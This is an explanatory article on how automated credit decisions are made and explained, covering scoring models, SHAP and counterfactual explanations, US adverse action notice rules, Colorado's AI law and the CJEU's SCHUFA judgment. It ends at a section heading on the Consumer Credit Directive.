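# Explanation, verification and human review of automated credit decisions

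## How an automated credit decision is made and what the law asks of it

A credit score is a number that estimates how reliably a person will repay a debt. Lenders compare it with a pass mark. For small loans, that comparison can be the whole decision, and no employee looks at the application before the applicant gets an answer. Automation is attractive because lenders receive so many applications. In 2024, US consumers sent more than 150 million credit card applications to eight large issuers, according to *The Consumer Credit Card Market* (2025), a report to Congress by the CFPB, the federal consumer finance agency. The issuers approved 41% of applications for general purpose cards, with rates ranging from 13% for applicants with the lowest scores to 84% for those with the highest. In Germany, the credit agency SCHUFA holds data on about 68 million people, nearly every adult, and companies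 routinely run a credit check when someone opens a current account or signs a mobile phone contract, according to *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), a paper by vzbv, the national federation of consumer organisations.

A refusal can rest on a wrong record, a crude rule or a sound estimate, and applicants can rarely tell which from the refusal letter. So the law gives them some rights against lenders. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant its reasons. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions and gives people rights to information about such decisions.

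### From application to refusal

The applicant states income, occupation and similar details on a form. The lender then buys a report from a credit agency, which collects records of loans, cards, phone contracts and missed payments and sells them to other companies. The report usually comes with a score. To calculate it, the German agency SCHUFA assigns each person to statistical groups of people whose data looked similar in the past, and in effect uses the groups' repayment records as the forecast for that person.

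A model then turns the form and the report into a score of the lender's own. An invented lender, with only three inputs, makes the arithmetic visible:

Score = 500 + 2 × (income in thousands) − 2 × (percentage of card limit used) + 10 × (years of credit history)

The pass mark is 600. An applicant has an income of 40,000, uses 60% of the card limit and has eight years of credit history. The score is 500 + 80 − 120 + 80 = 540, which is 60 points short, so the lender refuses the application. Real lenders can use fixed cutoffs too. The CFPB quotes Wells Fargo telling investors in 2024 that it was opening no new card accounts below a score of 660.

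Behind a real refusal there may be several firms. SCHUFA describes its own score as merely an aid: each company sets its own conditions, many run their own scoring systems, and a bank considering a loan also looks at income and occupation, which SCHUFA does not store. For that reason, it says, it cannot tell anyone which score will secure a contract. (The EU's highest court has since taken a less modest view of the agency's part.)

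A software vendor may supply the model. Upstart, a US company, offers lenders an online application process, a machine learning credit model and applicant verification. According to the rating agency KBRA, lenders use these to make loans under their own underwriting standards. Upstart (2025) reports that it has more than 100 bank and credit union partners and that 91% of the 428,056 loans made through its platform in the third quarter of 2025 were fully automated, meaning that they required no human involvement on Upstart's side. The figure covers only loans that were made, so it doesn't show who, if anyone, reviews refusals, which are the cases where people want reasons.

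The last possible participant is a reviewer, an employee who can confirm or change what the model recommends. In mid-2025 thirteen banks described their practice to the European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the largest banks in the euro area. According to the ECB's *AI workshops with banks 2025* (2025), the banks' credit models support decisions by people, except for small retail loans. The banks automate those "sometimes" according to one page of the document and "often" according to another. They also meant different things by a "human in the loop". In some cases the human only explained the decision to customers who asked and could not change it, and so was not a reviewer in the sense used here. The sample is small, and the ECB did not assess the banks' accounts.

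Because the work is divided this way, someone who wants to understand one refusal may have to write to two or three companies. The agency knows how it built its score but not where the lender set the pass mark. The lender knows the pass mark but may have received only a number from the agency or the vendor, with no explanation of how it was calculated.

### Models simple enough to read

Anyone can check the invented lender's sum by hand. *Explainable AI in Finance* (2025), from the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, classes linear formulas such as this one, rule-based systems and decision trees as models that people can interpret from the outset.

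In 2026 SCHUFA introduced a real formula of this kind on a national scale. Its score runs from 100 to 999 and adds up points from twelve criteria, whereas the old method, according to PwC Legal, used about 250 data points. One criterion, the age of the oldest credit card, closely resembles the "years of credit history" in the invented formula. SCHUFA gives no points for a card less than six months old, 14 points after that, 59 in the fifth year and a maximum of 81 from fifteen years. A person with no credit card gets 24, so taking out a first card lowers the score at first. Few people would guess this, but anyone can look up the points.

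People still complain about their SCHUFA scores, even though they can now look them up. Between March and May 2026, the German consumer advice centres collected cases of people who could not follow their new score. vzbv warns that these are conspicuous cases and do not show how common the problem is. One man with more than 300,000 euros at his disposal and no debts felt wronged by a score of 695. Another person asked what his flat had to do with his finances. SCHUFA says its statistics link a recent move to a higher risk of payment trouble, so time at the current address earns between 0 and 94 points. That explains how the address affects the score, but publishing the points table does not settle whether it should count. Understanding the score also does not explain the lender's decision, because the lender sets the pass mark. The move to the new score is slow. About a quarter of the companies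 that used the old industry scores had switched when SCHUFA last gave a figure, and the transition runs to the end of 2028, partly because banks generally need their supervisor's approval.

Many lenders' own models are harder to read. *AI's impact on banking* (Singh, Schupbach and colleagues, 2025) reports that the thirteen banks in the ECB's workshops mainly score credit with models built from decision trees. A single tree sorts applicants by a chain of yes-or-no questions, which a person can follow. But a model may add up the results of hundreds of trees, and then the effect of one input depends on the values of the others: using 60% of the card limit might lower the score of an applicant with three years of history far more than that of an applicant with fifteen. No table can therefore list a fixed effect for each input. The banks accept this because they find such models more accurate.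 Software has to work out afterwards, from the model's inputs and outputs, why a particular applicant got a particular result. None of the thirteen banks lets a model keep learning once it is in use, so the model behind a refusal should still be there to examine when the applicant complains, unless the lender has replaced it.

### What counts as an explanation

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, Bank for International Settlements, 2025) defines explainability as the extent to which a person can explain a model's output to someone else. Two techniques are the most widely used for explaining single credit decisions.

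Feature attribution gives each input a share of the difference between the applicant's score and a reference score, often the average score of some reference group. The shares add up to that difference exactly. For the invented lender:

applicant's score − reference score = share of income + share of card use + share of credit history

In a complex model, each input's share of the score is not obvious, because its effect depends on the other inputs. The usual solution, the Shapley value, comes from game theory. It is the average change in the score when an input is added, taken over every possible order of adding the inputs. In practice, programs take shortcuts because the number of orders grows very quickly with the number of inputs. *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025) uses the best-known version, SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in 2017. The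 lender chooses the reference group, and a different group can yield a different main reason for the same refusal.

A counterfactual explanation states what would have had to be different for the result to change, rather than giving shares. The CFA Institute gives the example of a lender telling an applicant that the loan would have been approved if their income had been $5,000 higher. There is usually more than one such statement. The invented applicant, for example, could reach 600 in several ways, some quicker than others. State and colleagues prefer the word "contrastive", to avoid confusion with counterfactuals in causal statistics. The caution is sensible, because the statement describes what the model would do with other data, not whether the applicant would then repay.

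Both techniques can produce a false account. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model did with this input. Suppose the invented lender wrote that it refused because of a short time in the current job. The formula has no such input, so the letter would be unfaithful, and anyone who had the formula could see that. If the model consisted of several hundred decision trees on the lender's own server, the applicant could not tell. *The explanation dialogues* assumes for its test case that the bank's explanations are faithful to the model, though it acknowledges that bank and customer may have opposed interests. In an actual dispute, that assumption would have to be proved.

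### Who is asking

The CFA Institute argues for identifying who needs an explanation before choosing a method. Its report covers six groups of users, from regulators to traders, but omits courts and the employees who review refusals. Both matter a great deal in consumer credit.

Applicants need a short explanation that they can act on. They want to know whether a record is wrong, what they could do differently and whether it is worth objecting. An accurate list of forty attributions would not help them. A reviewer deciding whether to depart from the recommendation needs to know which inputs influenced it and what information the model lacked, such as a change of job last week. Both need what *The explanation dialogues* calls a *local* explanation, one that concerns a single decision.

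Supervisors, the public authorities that oversee banks and data protection, mostly need the *global* kind, which covers the model as a whole. BaFin, the German financial supervisor, explained in 2019 that it reviews agency scores indirectly when they feed into the internal ratings banks use to set their capital. It examines the quality and performance of the rating model and treats the scores as one input. A model can pass such a review and still be wrong about a particular person. A court hearing that person's case has to establish what happened and whether the lender met its legal duty. It needs evidence that the other side can test, but the lender may plead business secrecy. A plain-language letter gives the applicant the explanation they asked for, but it isn't proof that the explanation is accurate.

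### Four questions

A lender could explain a decision by saying that the score was too low, naming the main factors, giving the points for each, or disclosing the formula. US law requires "specific and accurate reasons", according to the CFA Institute's summary. The GDPR entitles people to intelligible information about how the scoring works. Its preamble protects trade secrets, but official guidance that State and colleagues cite does not let a firm use that protection to withhold information altogether. The balance between the applicant's interest in detail and the lender's interest in secrecy lies somewhere between giving only the score and disclosing the formula, and much of the litigation concerns how much detail the lender must give.

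Whether a lender must explain a credit decision depends partly on Article 22 of the GDPR, which applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows such decisions where a contract makes them necessary, the person has explicitly consented or a law authorises them. Under the first two exceptions, the lender must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. The words "right to obtain an explanation" appear only in the preamble, so scholars argued for years over whether the right exists. It may also be unclear whether a decision was solely automated. When both an agency and a bank clerk are involved, it can be hard to tell which step was the decision and whether a person made it. Newer rules with their own triggers include a German scoring provision that applies from November 2026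 and the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including credit scoring, which will apply from 2 December 2027, according to the trade site banking.vision.

The lender usually holds the model, the data and the software that generated the explanation. A supervisor can inspect these and a court can order the lender to produce them, but an applicant can do neither. Cryptographers have proposed another way to check an explanation, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that someone carried out a calculation correctly without revealing its secret inputs.

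A right to human intervention is useful only if the reviewer has the authority, information and time to decide differently, and actually considers the case. Automation bias makes that consideration less likely. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes this bias as relying too much on automated output while discounting information that contradicts it, and distinguishes two errors. The first is acting on wrong advice, for example when the model marks an applicant down for a stranger's unpaid bill and the reviewer confirms the refusal. The second is missing a problem the model did not flag, as when it approves an applicant who typed an extra zero into the income field and nobody checks the application.

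Showing the reviewer an explanation does not reliably prevent automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that audit software, reports from research on people that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task oneself. The invented formula would meet that condition, but a set of Shapley values from several hundred trees probably would not. The AI Act requires providers to enable the people who oversee high-risk systems to "remain aware" of the bias, a phrase that *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) calls vague. Lack of awareness may not be the main obstacle, however. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment with 2,784 participants in which people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort. Reviewers face the same condition if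 they must justify reversals in writing but not confirmations.

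## Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Creditors in the United States must give reasons for refusing credit, whether software or a person made the decision. Congress added this requirement in 1976 to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a law against discrimination in lending. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, an article in *Consumer Compliance Outlook*, a Federal Reserve publication for compliance staff, quotes a passage from the legislative history. In that passage, Congress expected people to benefit from learning that the problem was, for example, a recent change of job or too much existing debt, rather than only that they did not meet the lender's standards.

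According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the notice is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions. It is also meant to give applicants the reasons so that they can improve their finances or get the lender to correct a mistake.

### What the notice must contain

Regulation B, the federal rule that implements ECOA, requires a lender to send an adverse action notice when it refuses an application, closes an existing account, changes an account's terms for the worse or declines to raise a credit limit. An informal answer can also count as a refusal. For example, a lender has refused an application if it looks at someone's details and tells them it would not approve a mortgage because of a past bankruptcy. These rules apply whether or not the decision was automated, whereas the strongest European rights depend on whether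 it was solely automated.

If someone applies to several lenders through an intermediary and accepts one offer, the other lenders do not have to send a notice. Businesses with revenue above $1 million get written reasons only if they ask for them in writing.

The lender has 30 days from receiving a completed application to give its answer. If it refuses, it can either send the reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to them. An applicant who is told only of the right has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to reply, so a person who asks on the last day may not learn the reasons until four months after applying.

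The reasons must be "specific" and must include the "principal" ones. Under the rule, in the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender may not give as its reason that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or reach a qualifying score. The invented lender from the previous section therefore could not give "your score was 540 and we require 600" as its reason.

The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered. When the lender refuses on the basis of a score, the reasons may relate only to factors that the scoring system scored. The lender may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not understand why it matters. The commentary gives the age of the applicant's car as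 an example.

The lender does not have to tell the applicant how or why a factor counted against them. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. The invented applicant's letter might therefore list only length of credit history, income and proportion of card limit used, with no points or pass mark. Anyone can look up far more than that about a SCHUFA score.

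The commentary also covers refusals in which a person took part. If the applicant fails at the scoring stage, the reasons must come from the score. If the applicant passes and a reviewer then refuses credit, the reasons must come from what the reviewer looked at, even where the score used the same factors. Some lenders send borderline scores to a reviewer, and if that reviewer refuses, the reasons must come from both the score and the review. To comply, a lender has to know what its reviewers considered, and it cannot learn this from a log that records only a click on "confirm".

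Under a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that used a credit score from an agency must also disclose that score and up to four key factors that lowered it, or five if one of them is the number of recent credit inquiries. Because these factors explain only the score, they do not satisfy the lender's duty under ECOA to explain its decision, so an applicant may get two lists of factors in one envelope. The sample forms in Regulation B have room for both.

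### Choosing the principal reasons

An income of 40,000 loses an applicant points only in comparison with a higher income, so a lender has to decide which income to compare it with. The commentary does not require a particular method but describes two that comply. A lender may compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for applicants whose total score was at or slightly above the pass mark. It then gives as reasons the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below that average.

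The invented lender's formula was 500 + 2 × (income in thousands) − 2 × (percentage of card limit used) + 10 × (years of credit history). Suppose its applicants on average earn 55,000, use 50% of their card limit and have 12 years of history, which gives a score of 630. Those at the pass mark earn 45,000, use 35% and have eight years, which gives 600. The refused applicant's shortfall on income against all applicants is then 2 × (55 − 40) = 30 points. The other shortfalls follow in the same way:

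| | Refused applicant | All applicants | Shortfall | Applicants at the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (thousands) | 40 | 55 | 30 | 45 | 10 |
| Card limit used | 60% | 50% | 20 | 35% | 50 |
| Years of history | 8 | 12 | 40 | 8 | 0 |
| Total score | 540 | 630 | 90 | 600 | 60 |

Measured against all applicants, the main reason is a short credit history, followed by income and then card use. Measured against applicants at the pass mark, the main reason is card use, income is a distant second, and credit history drops out altogether. Regulation B permits both letters, and both are faithful, since each correctly reports what the formula did relative to its reference group. (In a formula as simple as this one the shortfalls are also the Shapley values, because the order in which one adds the inputs makes no difference.)

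The two letters would lead the applicant to take different steps, though. If only the credit history changed, the applicant would have to wait six years to pass. Cutting card use from 60% to 30% would bring the score to exactly 600.

Now suppose the 60% figure is wrong because the credit agency has an old card limit on file, and the true figure is 30%. The applicant should have passed. If the lender compares the applicant with all applicants and names two reasons, the letter lists history and income and gives the applicant no cause to check the card entry. The lender could defend leaving out card use, because it accounts for only 20 of the 90 points and § 1002.9 does not set how large a shortfall makes a reason "principal". If the lender had compared the applicant with those at the pass mark, the letter would have listed card use first.

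The commentary also allows any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of one of these two. That is a weak constraint, because the two can give different main reasons for the same refusal. The average of all applicants is practical because it is easy to calculate when the lender builds the model and doesn't change when the lender moves its pass mark. But a refusal letter is supposed to explain why this person was not approved, and people who were only just approved seem a more natural comparison for that.

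Even when a lender explains a refusal by comparing the applicant with people at the pass mark, it has some discretion over which people to use. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated credit records and a model made of many decision trees. One refused applicant had a recent serious delinquency, meaning a payment long overdue, and used 53% of the available revolving credit. Compared with a broad sample of applicants who had narrowly passed, the delinquency contributed most to the gap. Sudjianto and Burakov then compared the same applicant with passing applicants whose delinquency histories were more similar and who used 27% of their revolving credit on average. Revolving credit use then became the main reason, although the applicant's record and the model were the same.

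They also separate two things that a reader of a refusal letter could easily confuse: how much a factor lowered the score, and how much it reveals about the risk of default. They measure the second by comparing the odds of default with and without the factor, given everything else on file. In their illustration, otherwise identical applicants default 10% of the time. Once the lender knows how this applicant uses revolving credit, the estimate rises to 20%, which multiplies the odds by 2.25, from 0.10/0.90 to 0.20/0.80. If payment history and recent inquiries already point to financial stress, learning about card use may barely change the odds, even though the model takes off many points for it. An adverse action notice explains only the points, so an applicant who reads "proportion of card limit used" learns what the model penalised but should not infer that it made them a worse risk.

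### Complex models and the withdrawn circulars

When a model is a formula with three inputs, someone can work out the reasons for a refusal by hand. In its 2022 circular, the CFPB considered whether lenders must still give reasons when they cannot work them out, and concluded that ECOA makes no exception for technology. A lender may not use a model for credit decisions if the model is too opaque for the lender to give specific and accurate reasons, and not understanding its own model is no defence.

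In a footnote, the CFPB addressed software that explains a model's decisions after the fact, as SHAP does. It warned that such methods only approximate the model, so lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of the approximation, which may be impossible with less interpretable models. For lenders who rely on such software, this was arguably the most demanding part of the document.

A second CFPB circular, in 2023, dealt with vague reasons. It used an example from Regulation B's commentary on the sample forms, in a passage reprinted by Compliance Alliance, an adviser to banks. The sample form's checklist includes "insufficient credit references", but a lender that considers only references from banks should write "insufficient bank references" instead. The 2022 circular had already stated that lenders do not comply by ticking whichever listed reason comes closest.

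In May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars as part of a wider withdrawal of its guidance. The duty remains, because the circulars only interpreted the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary, including the requirement that reasons "accurately describe" the factors scored. A lender with an opaque model still has to satisfy that requirement, but the CFPB's published view on how it applies to after-the-fact explanations is gone. Section 1002.9 requires accurate reasons, but it neither requires lenders to validate their explanation software nor specifies how to do so.

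On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under this test, a lending practice could break the law without intent to discriminate if it had a discriminatory effect that the lender could not justify. Under the amended commentary, reproduced in the National Law Review's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a neutral criterion is discriminatory only if the lender designed or applied it as a stand-in for a protected characteristic, intending to favour or harm people because of that characteristic.

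The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other organisations sued on 27 May, arguing among other things that ECOA does allow claims based on effects. According to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a legal blog, they did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, so it took effect on 21 July. Written arguments will continue until 12 January 2027, and the blog predicts that the losing side will appeal.

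The amendments did not change the notice, but they limit what an applicant can do with it. Someone who learns that "length of residence" counted against them, and believes this factor mostly hurts one ethnic group, can no longer rely on Regulation B unless they can show intent. The accuracy of the stated reasons therefore matters a good deal for what remains of the notice's first purpose, because a lender that refused someone over a protected characteristic would have a strong incentive to give a harmless reason instead.

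### When tests of faithfulness disagree

A lender that uses a complex model needs some way to measure how faithful an explanation is. Researchers have proposed many measures, but *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) shows that they can rank the same explanations in opposite orders, so the choice of measure partly determines which explanation counts as faithful.

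Their proof uses a made-up model with four inputs, here called A, B, C and D, each of which is either on or off. The score measures how strongly the model supports its result, such as a refusal. The score is 20 with all four inputs on. Switching off A alone lowers it by 12, B alone by 3, C alone by 2 and D alone by 1. Each of three competing explanations gives every input a share, and its reasons would be the two inputs with the largest shares.

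| Shares given to A, B, C, D | Reasons named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | A and B | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | B and C | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | C and D | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Infidelity measures how far the shares are from predicting changes in the score. Here it is the average squared difference between each input's share and the drop in the score from switching off that input alone. In the explanation that names A and B, every share equals the corresponding drop, so the infidelity is zero.

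Sufficiency measures whether the named reasons are enough to produce the score by themselves. One keeps the two named inputs, switches off the others and measures how far the score falls. With only A and B, it falls from 20 to 1, a loss of 19 points. With only B and C, the loss is 13 points, so that pair does better on this measure.

Comprehensiveness measures whether the result depends on the two reasons an explanation names, by removing them and keeping the rest. Removing C and D lowers the score by 19, the largest drop among the three explanations, so the explanation that names C and D ranks first.

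Each explanation scores best on one of the three measures. A and B alone give a score of only 1, which counts against naming A and B on sufficiency and in favour of naming C and D on comprehensiveness. The measures disagree because the inputs work jointly. A has a large effect when the other three are on, but hardly any when only B is on. In the invented lender's formula every input has a fixed effect, so the correct shortfalls would score best on all three measures once the lender had chosen a reference group. The example proves that reversals can occur, but it doesn't show how often they occur in real credit models.

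All three measures judge accuracy by whether the explanation's claim about the model matches the model's scores. They differ over what that claim is, so Shanklin and colleagues reject both the view that two of the measures are wrong and the view that all three are noisy measures of the same quantity. A bare list of reasons leaves the claim open. "Credit history and income" might mean that the refusal depended on these two factors, that these two were enough for a refusal, or that they contributed the most points. Someone has to settle which meaning the letter intends before anyone can check whether it is true.

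To make such choices visible, they break each measure into three parts: which alternative inputs to compare with the applicant's data, what response from the model counts in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the comparisons into a single number. They rewrite eight published measures in this form. They suggest that the setting in which people use an explanation can justify some of these choices, and they try this out on adverse action notices.

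Their test case is a procedure that Vijayan Nair, Sudjianto and other researchers at Wells Fargo proposed in 2022, and that the bank later applied to patent. The procedure first groups related inputs into factors that a letter can name; several measures of credit history might form one factor. It then uses Shapley values to divide the gap between an approved reference profile and the applicant's profile among the factors. The factors with the largest shares become the reasons in the letter. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this ranking is equivalent to a measure of faithfulness. The procedure therefore assumes a standard for an accurate notice, which the law may or may not support.

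They find that it does support one answer on the reference profile, which is an applicant just above the pass mark. A notice explains why the lender refused an applicant, so the comparison should be with the standard for approval. One of the commentary's two accepted methods uses applicants at or slightly above the pass mark. If the notice is supposed to teach applicants where they fell short, a profile just above the pass mark is also more useful than one far above it. Nair and colleagues allow for such a profile, but their own illustration uses a favourable one, at the 75th percentile of every input. A profile just above the pass mark would lead the invented lender to put card use first. The commentary still accepts the average of all applicants, so this is only an argument about which choice is best justified.

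There is no settled way to treat the joint effects of several factors. Shanklin and colleagues describe an applicant with four problems that raise the predicted risk of default. The increases are measured in log-odds, where a higher number means a higher risk. A short credit history and high card use add 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency adds 3, and recent inquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 each to history and card use, so a letter with two reasons would name delinquency and inquiries. Yet correcting the card use alone would remove the entire 4, more than correcting either named factor. If the card figure were a mistake, the letter would give the applicant no reason to check it.

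Ranking each factor by what would happen if it alone changed works in some cases, but it can miss the reason for a refusal. Suppose the model applies a penalty if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so this method gives neither factor any blame, and the letter to the applicant would omit the reason for the refusal. Regulation B requires the principal reasons but does not define how to rank them when factors act together, so it does not settle whether lenders should use this method.

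If the letter in the first example gave four reasons instead of two, it would list all four problems. The commentary's limit of about four reasons can therefore hide the difficulty in a small model, but a lender with twenty factors can still leave out the one that would have changed the result. Shanklin and colleagues want those who evaluate explanations to publish and justify the choices behind their measure. Regulation B does not require lenders to give applicants this kind of information. The study excludes refusals in which a reviewer took part, and it leaves the other two parts of the measure for later work: what counts in the explanation's favour and how to combine comparisons.

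### One hundred versions of the same model

Lenders retrain their models, and two training runs on the same records can produce slightly different models because the software that builds decision trees often works on random samples of the data. Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, tested whether explanations of the models' predictions stay consistent across such runs. They used the records of 30,000 credit card accounts in Taiwan from April to September 2005, about 22% of which defaulted the following month. They trained 100 models with XGBoost, a widely used program for building ensembles of decision trees, changing only the random seed, the number from which a program generates its chance choices.

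The models were almost equally good. One standard measure is the probability that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen non-defaulter, and it ranged only from 0.774 to 0.781. Lin and Wang then calculated SHAP values for every model, added up their absolute size over all accounts and ranked the inputs from most to least influential. There were 79 inputs, because they had split each category into separate yes-or-no columns. To measure how well the 100 rankings agreed, they used Kendall's W:

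W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

Here m is the number of rankings (100) and n is the number of inputs (79). S is the sum of the squared differences between each input's total rank across all the models and the average total. W is 0 if the rankings show no agreement and 1 if they are identical. W was 0.9775.

The top and bottom of the ranking were stable across the 100 models, but the middle varied a lot. The account's credit limit ranked first in 96 models and second in the other four. A two-month payment delay in September, the latest month, ranked second in 93. An eight-month delay in April, which applied to two of the 30,000 accounts, ranked last in every model. The input for whether the customer was carrying a balance in August took 25 different ranks, from 15th to 61st. W can still be close to 1 because, with 79 inputs, the wide distance between the stable top and bottom dominates the sum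 used to calculate it.

Lin and Wang conclude that lenders should examine an input with an unstable rank more closely before they cite it to customers. That is sensible, but they did not measure how stable the reasons in the letters are. They ranked the inputs by their influence across all accounts, whereas each letter concerns one person. An input that ranks 30th overall may be the main reason for refusing someone with an unusual record, and Lin and Wang did not test whether that person's top four reasons would stay the same from one model to the next. Splitting the categories probably also made the middle ranks look less stable. A lender that grouped related columns into a single factor, as the Wells Fargo procedure does, might see steadier ranks. Lin and Wang acknowledge that the study covers only one old data set and one type of model.

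Unstable reasons can still be faithful. If two models differ, two different lists of reasons can both be accurate, each for its own model, and Regulation B requires only that the reasons fit the system that made the decision. The instability can hurt applicants who act on the reasons they are given. Someone might pay down a card because it was listed in the letter, apply again after the lender has retrained its model, and be refused for a different reason.

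### Colorado's law on the data behind a refusal

In all these cases, the applicant sees only the reasons that the lender selected. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to banks, will require more. According to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026), a bank must clearly disclose that it uses AI in decisions that affect customers, show customers all the data that the AI used to refuse a loan or a new account, and give people a way to correct inaccuracies.

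For the invented applicant with the old card limit on file, this would solve the problem that the choice of reference group created. The bank would have to show the income of 40,000, the 60% and the eight years, whichever factors it named in its letter, and the applicant could see that the 60% was wrong. The applicant would still need the federal notice to learn which entries mattered most, because a list of data does not show that. Longer lists are also harder to check. A person can easily check three entries, but might well miss a wrong one among the roughly 250 data points that SCHUFA's old method used.

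PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Law has adopted rules that expressly count loan servicing and debt collection as financial or lending services. Banks will therefore have to look at automated decisions about existing customers too. The rules also specify when a company may decline a consumer's request for human review. Regulation B's notice requirements entitle a refused applicant to reasons but not to human review, so the lender decides whether anyone looks at the case again.

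In October, groups from banking, technology and other industries urged Colorado's attorney general to reconsider the draft rules, citing possible conflicts with existing laws and the short time to comply, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The complaint about time has some force, since PYMNTS reported the adoption of the rules on 2 December, 30 days before the law takes effect.

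## The SCHUFA judgment and when an explanation is owed

Unlike the American duty to give reasons, the GDPR's strongest rights depend on whether the decision was solely automated. When an agency calculates a score and a bank then refuses the loan, it is not obvious which step is the decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) answered that question in its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023. Other EU laws set their own conditions for when an explanation is owed, and the broadest of these for consumer credit has applied only since 20 November 2026.

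### A request that SCHUFA turned down

In the case behind the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

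In October 2018 she complained to the data protection commissioner of the German state of Hesse. The commissioner rejected the complaint in 2020 because there was no proof that SCHUFA had broken the German rules on scoring. She appealed to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision under Article 22. SCHUFA argued that the question no longer mattered, partly because it had already erased the score. The CJEU answered it anyway, more than five years after her complaint.

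The Wiesbaden court was worried about a gap in the law. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision, but only from the firm that makes it. If the lender's refusal was the only decision, OQ had no such claim against SCHUFA. She could ask the lender, but a lender generally doesn't know how the agency calculated the score. Both firms could then obey the law without giving her an explanation. The CJEU agreed that this would leave a gap, and saw a risk that firms would get around Article 22 by splitting the work between them.

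### A score as a decision

The CJEU split the test in Article 22 into three conditions: a decision, solely automated processing, and a legal or similarly significant effect.

The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU read the word broadly enough to include the result of a creditworthiness calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling, meaning the automated evaluation of a person, so the second condition was clearly met. For the third, the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's factual finding that too low a score leads a bank to refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases". It concluded that an agency takes an automated decision when it calculates a score and the firm receiving it "draws strongly" on that score in deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person.

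The CJEU therefore applied the word "solely" to the calculation of the score, not to the whole process leading to a refusal. A bank employee's involvement affects whether Article 22 covers the agency's score only if the employee's work makes the bank rely less on it.

The judgment gives people a right to information and also restricts scoring itself. The CJEU treated Article 22 as a prohibition that holds even if nobody invokes it, so an agency may calculate such scores only if an exception applies, such as a law that authorises the decision. The Wiesbaden court knew of only one German provision that might authorise SCHUFA's scoring, and it doubted that this one did, because the provision regulated the use of scores and not their calculation. The CJEU left that question to the Wiesbaden court. Germany's new scoring provision has applied since November 2026.

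### How much reliance is "strong"

The CJEU set no percentage for when a lender "draws strongly" on a score. It also described the score as playing "a determining role", and in the practice before it, a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. A bank that automatically refuses everyone below a cutoff plainly meets that standard. The judgment does not settle whether a bank meets it by refusing 60% of applicants with a low agency score and 40% of everyone else, though the score clearly matters there.

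It is also unclear whether reliance should be judged by the lender's general practice or case by case. The finding about "almost all cases" concerned general practice. But a lender may refuse an applicant with an excellent agency score because their income is low, and it would be odd to call the score the decision that harmed them. If the lender feeds the agency score into a model of several hundred decision trees, the score's weight differs from one applicant to the next.

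The agency cannot observe any of this, because each lender sets its own conditions. The same score could be an automated decision when SCHUFA sends it to one bank and only information when it sends it to another, so SCHUFA's duties would depend on how its customers use the score. To be safe, an agency will have to treat every score as a decision.

The judgment is even less clear about lenders that build their own models. The CJEU's argument about the gap depends on there being three parties, since a lender with its own model can explain it. *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), a commentary from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, reads the judgment more broadly, so that any fully automated part of a decision counts as an automated decision if it plays a determining role. On that reading, the invented lender's own score of 540 would be an automated decision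 even if an employee signed the refusal. The CJEU's broad idea of a "decision" supports this reading, but its argument about the gap does not. NYU's *Explaining Credit Scores* notes that the CJEU reaffirmed its position in the later Dun & Bradstreet Austria case, but there too an agency calculated the score and another firm, a mobile phone company, acted on it.

### The Consumer Credit Directive

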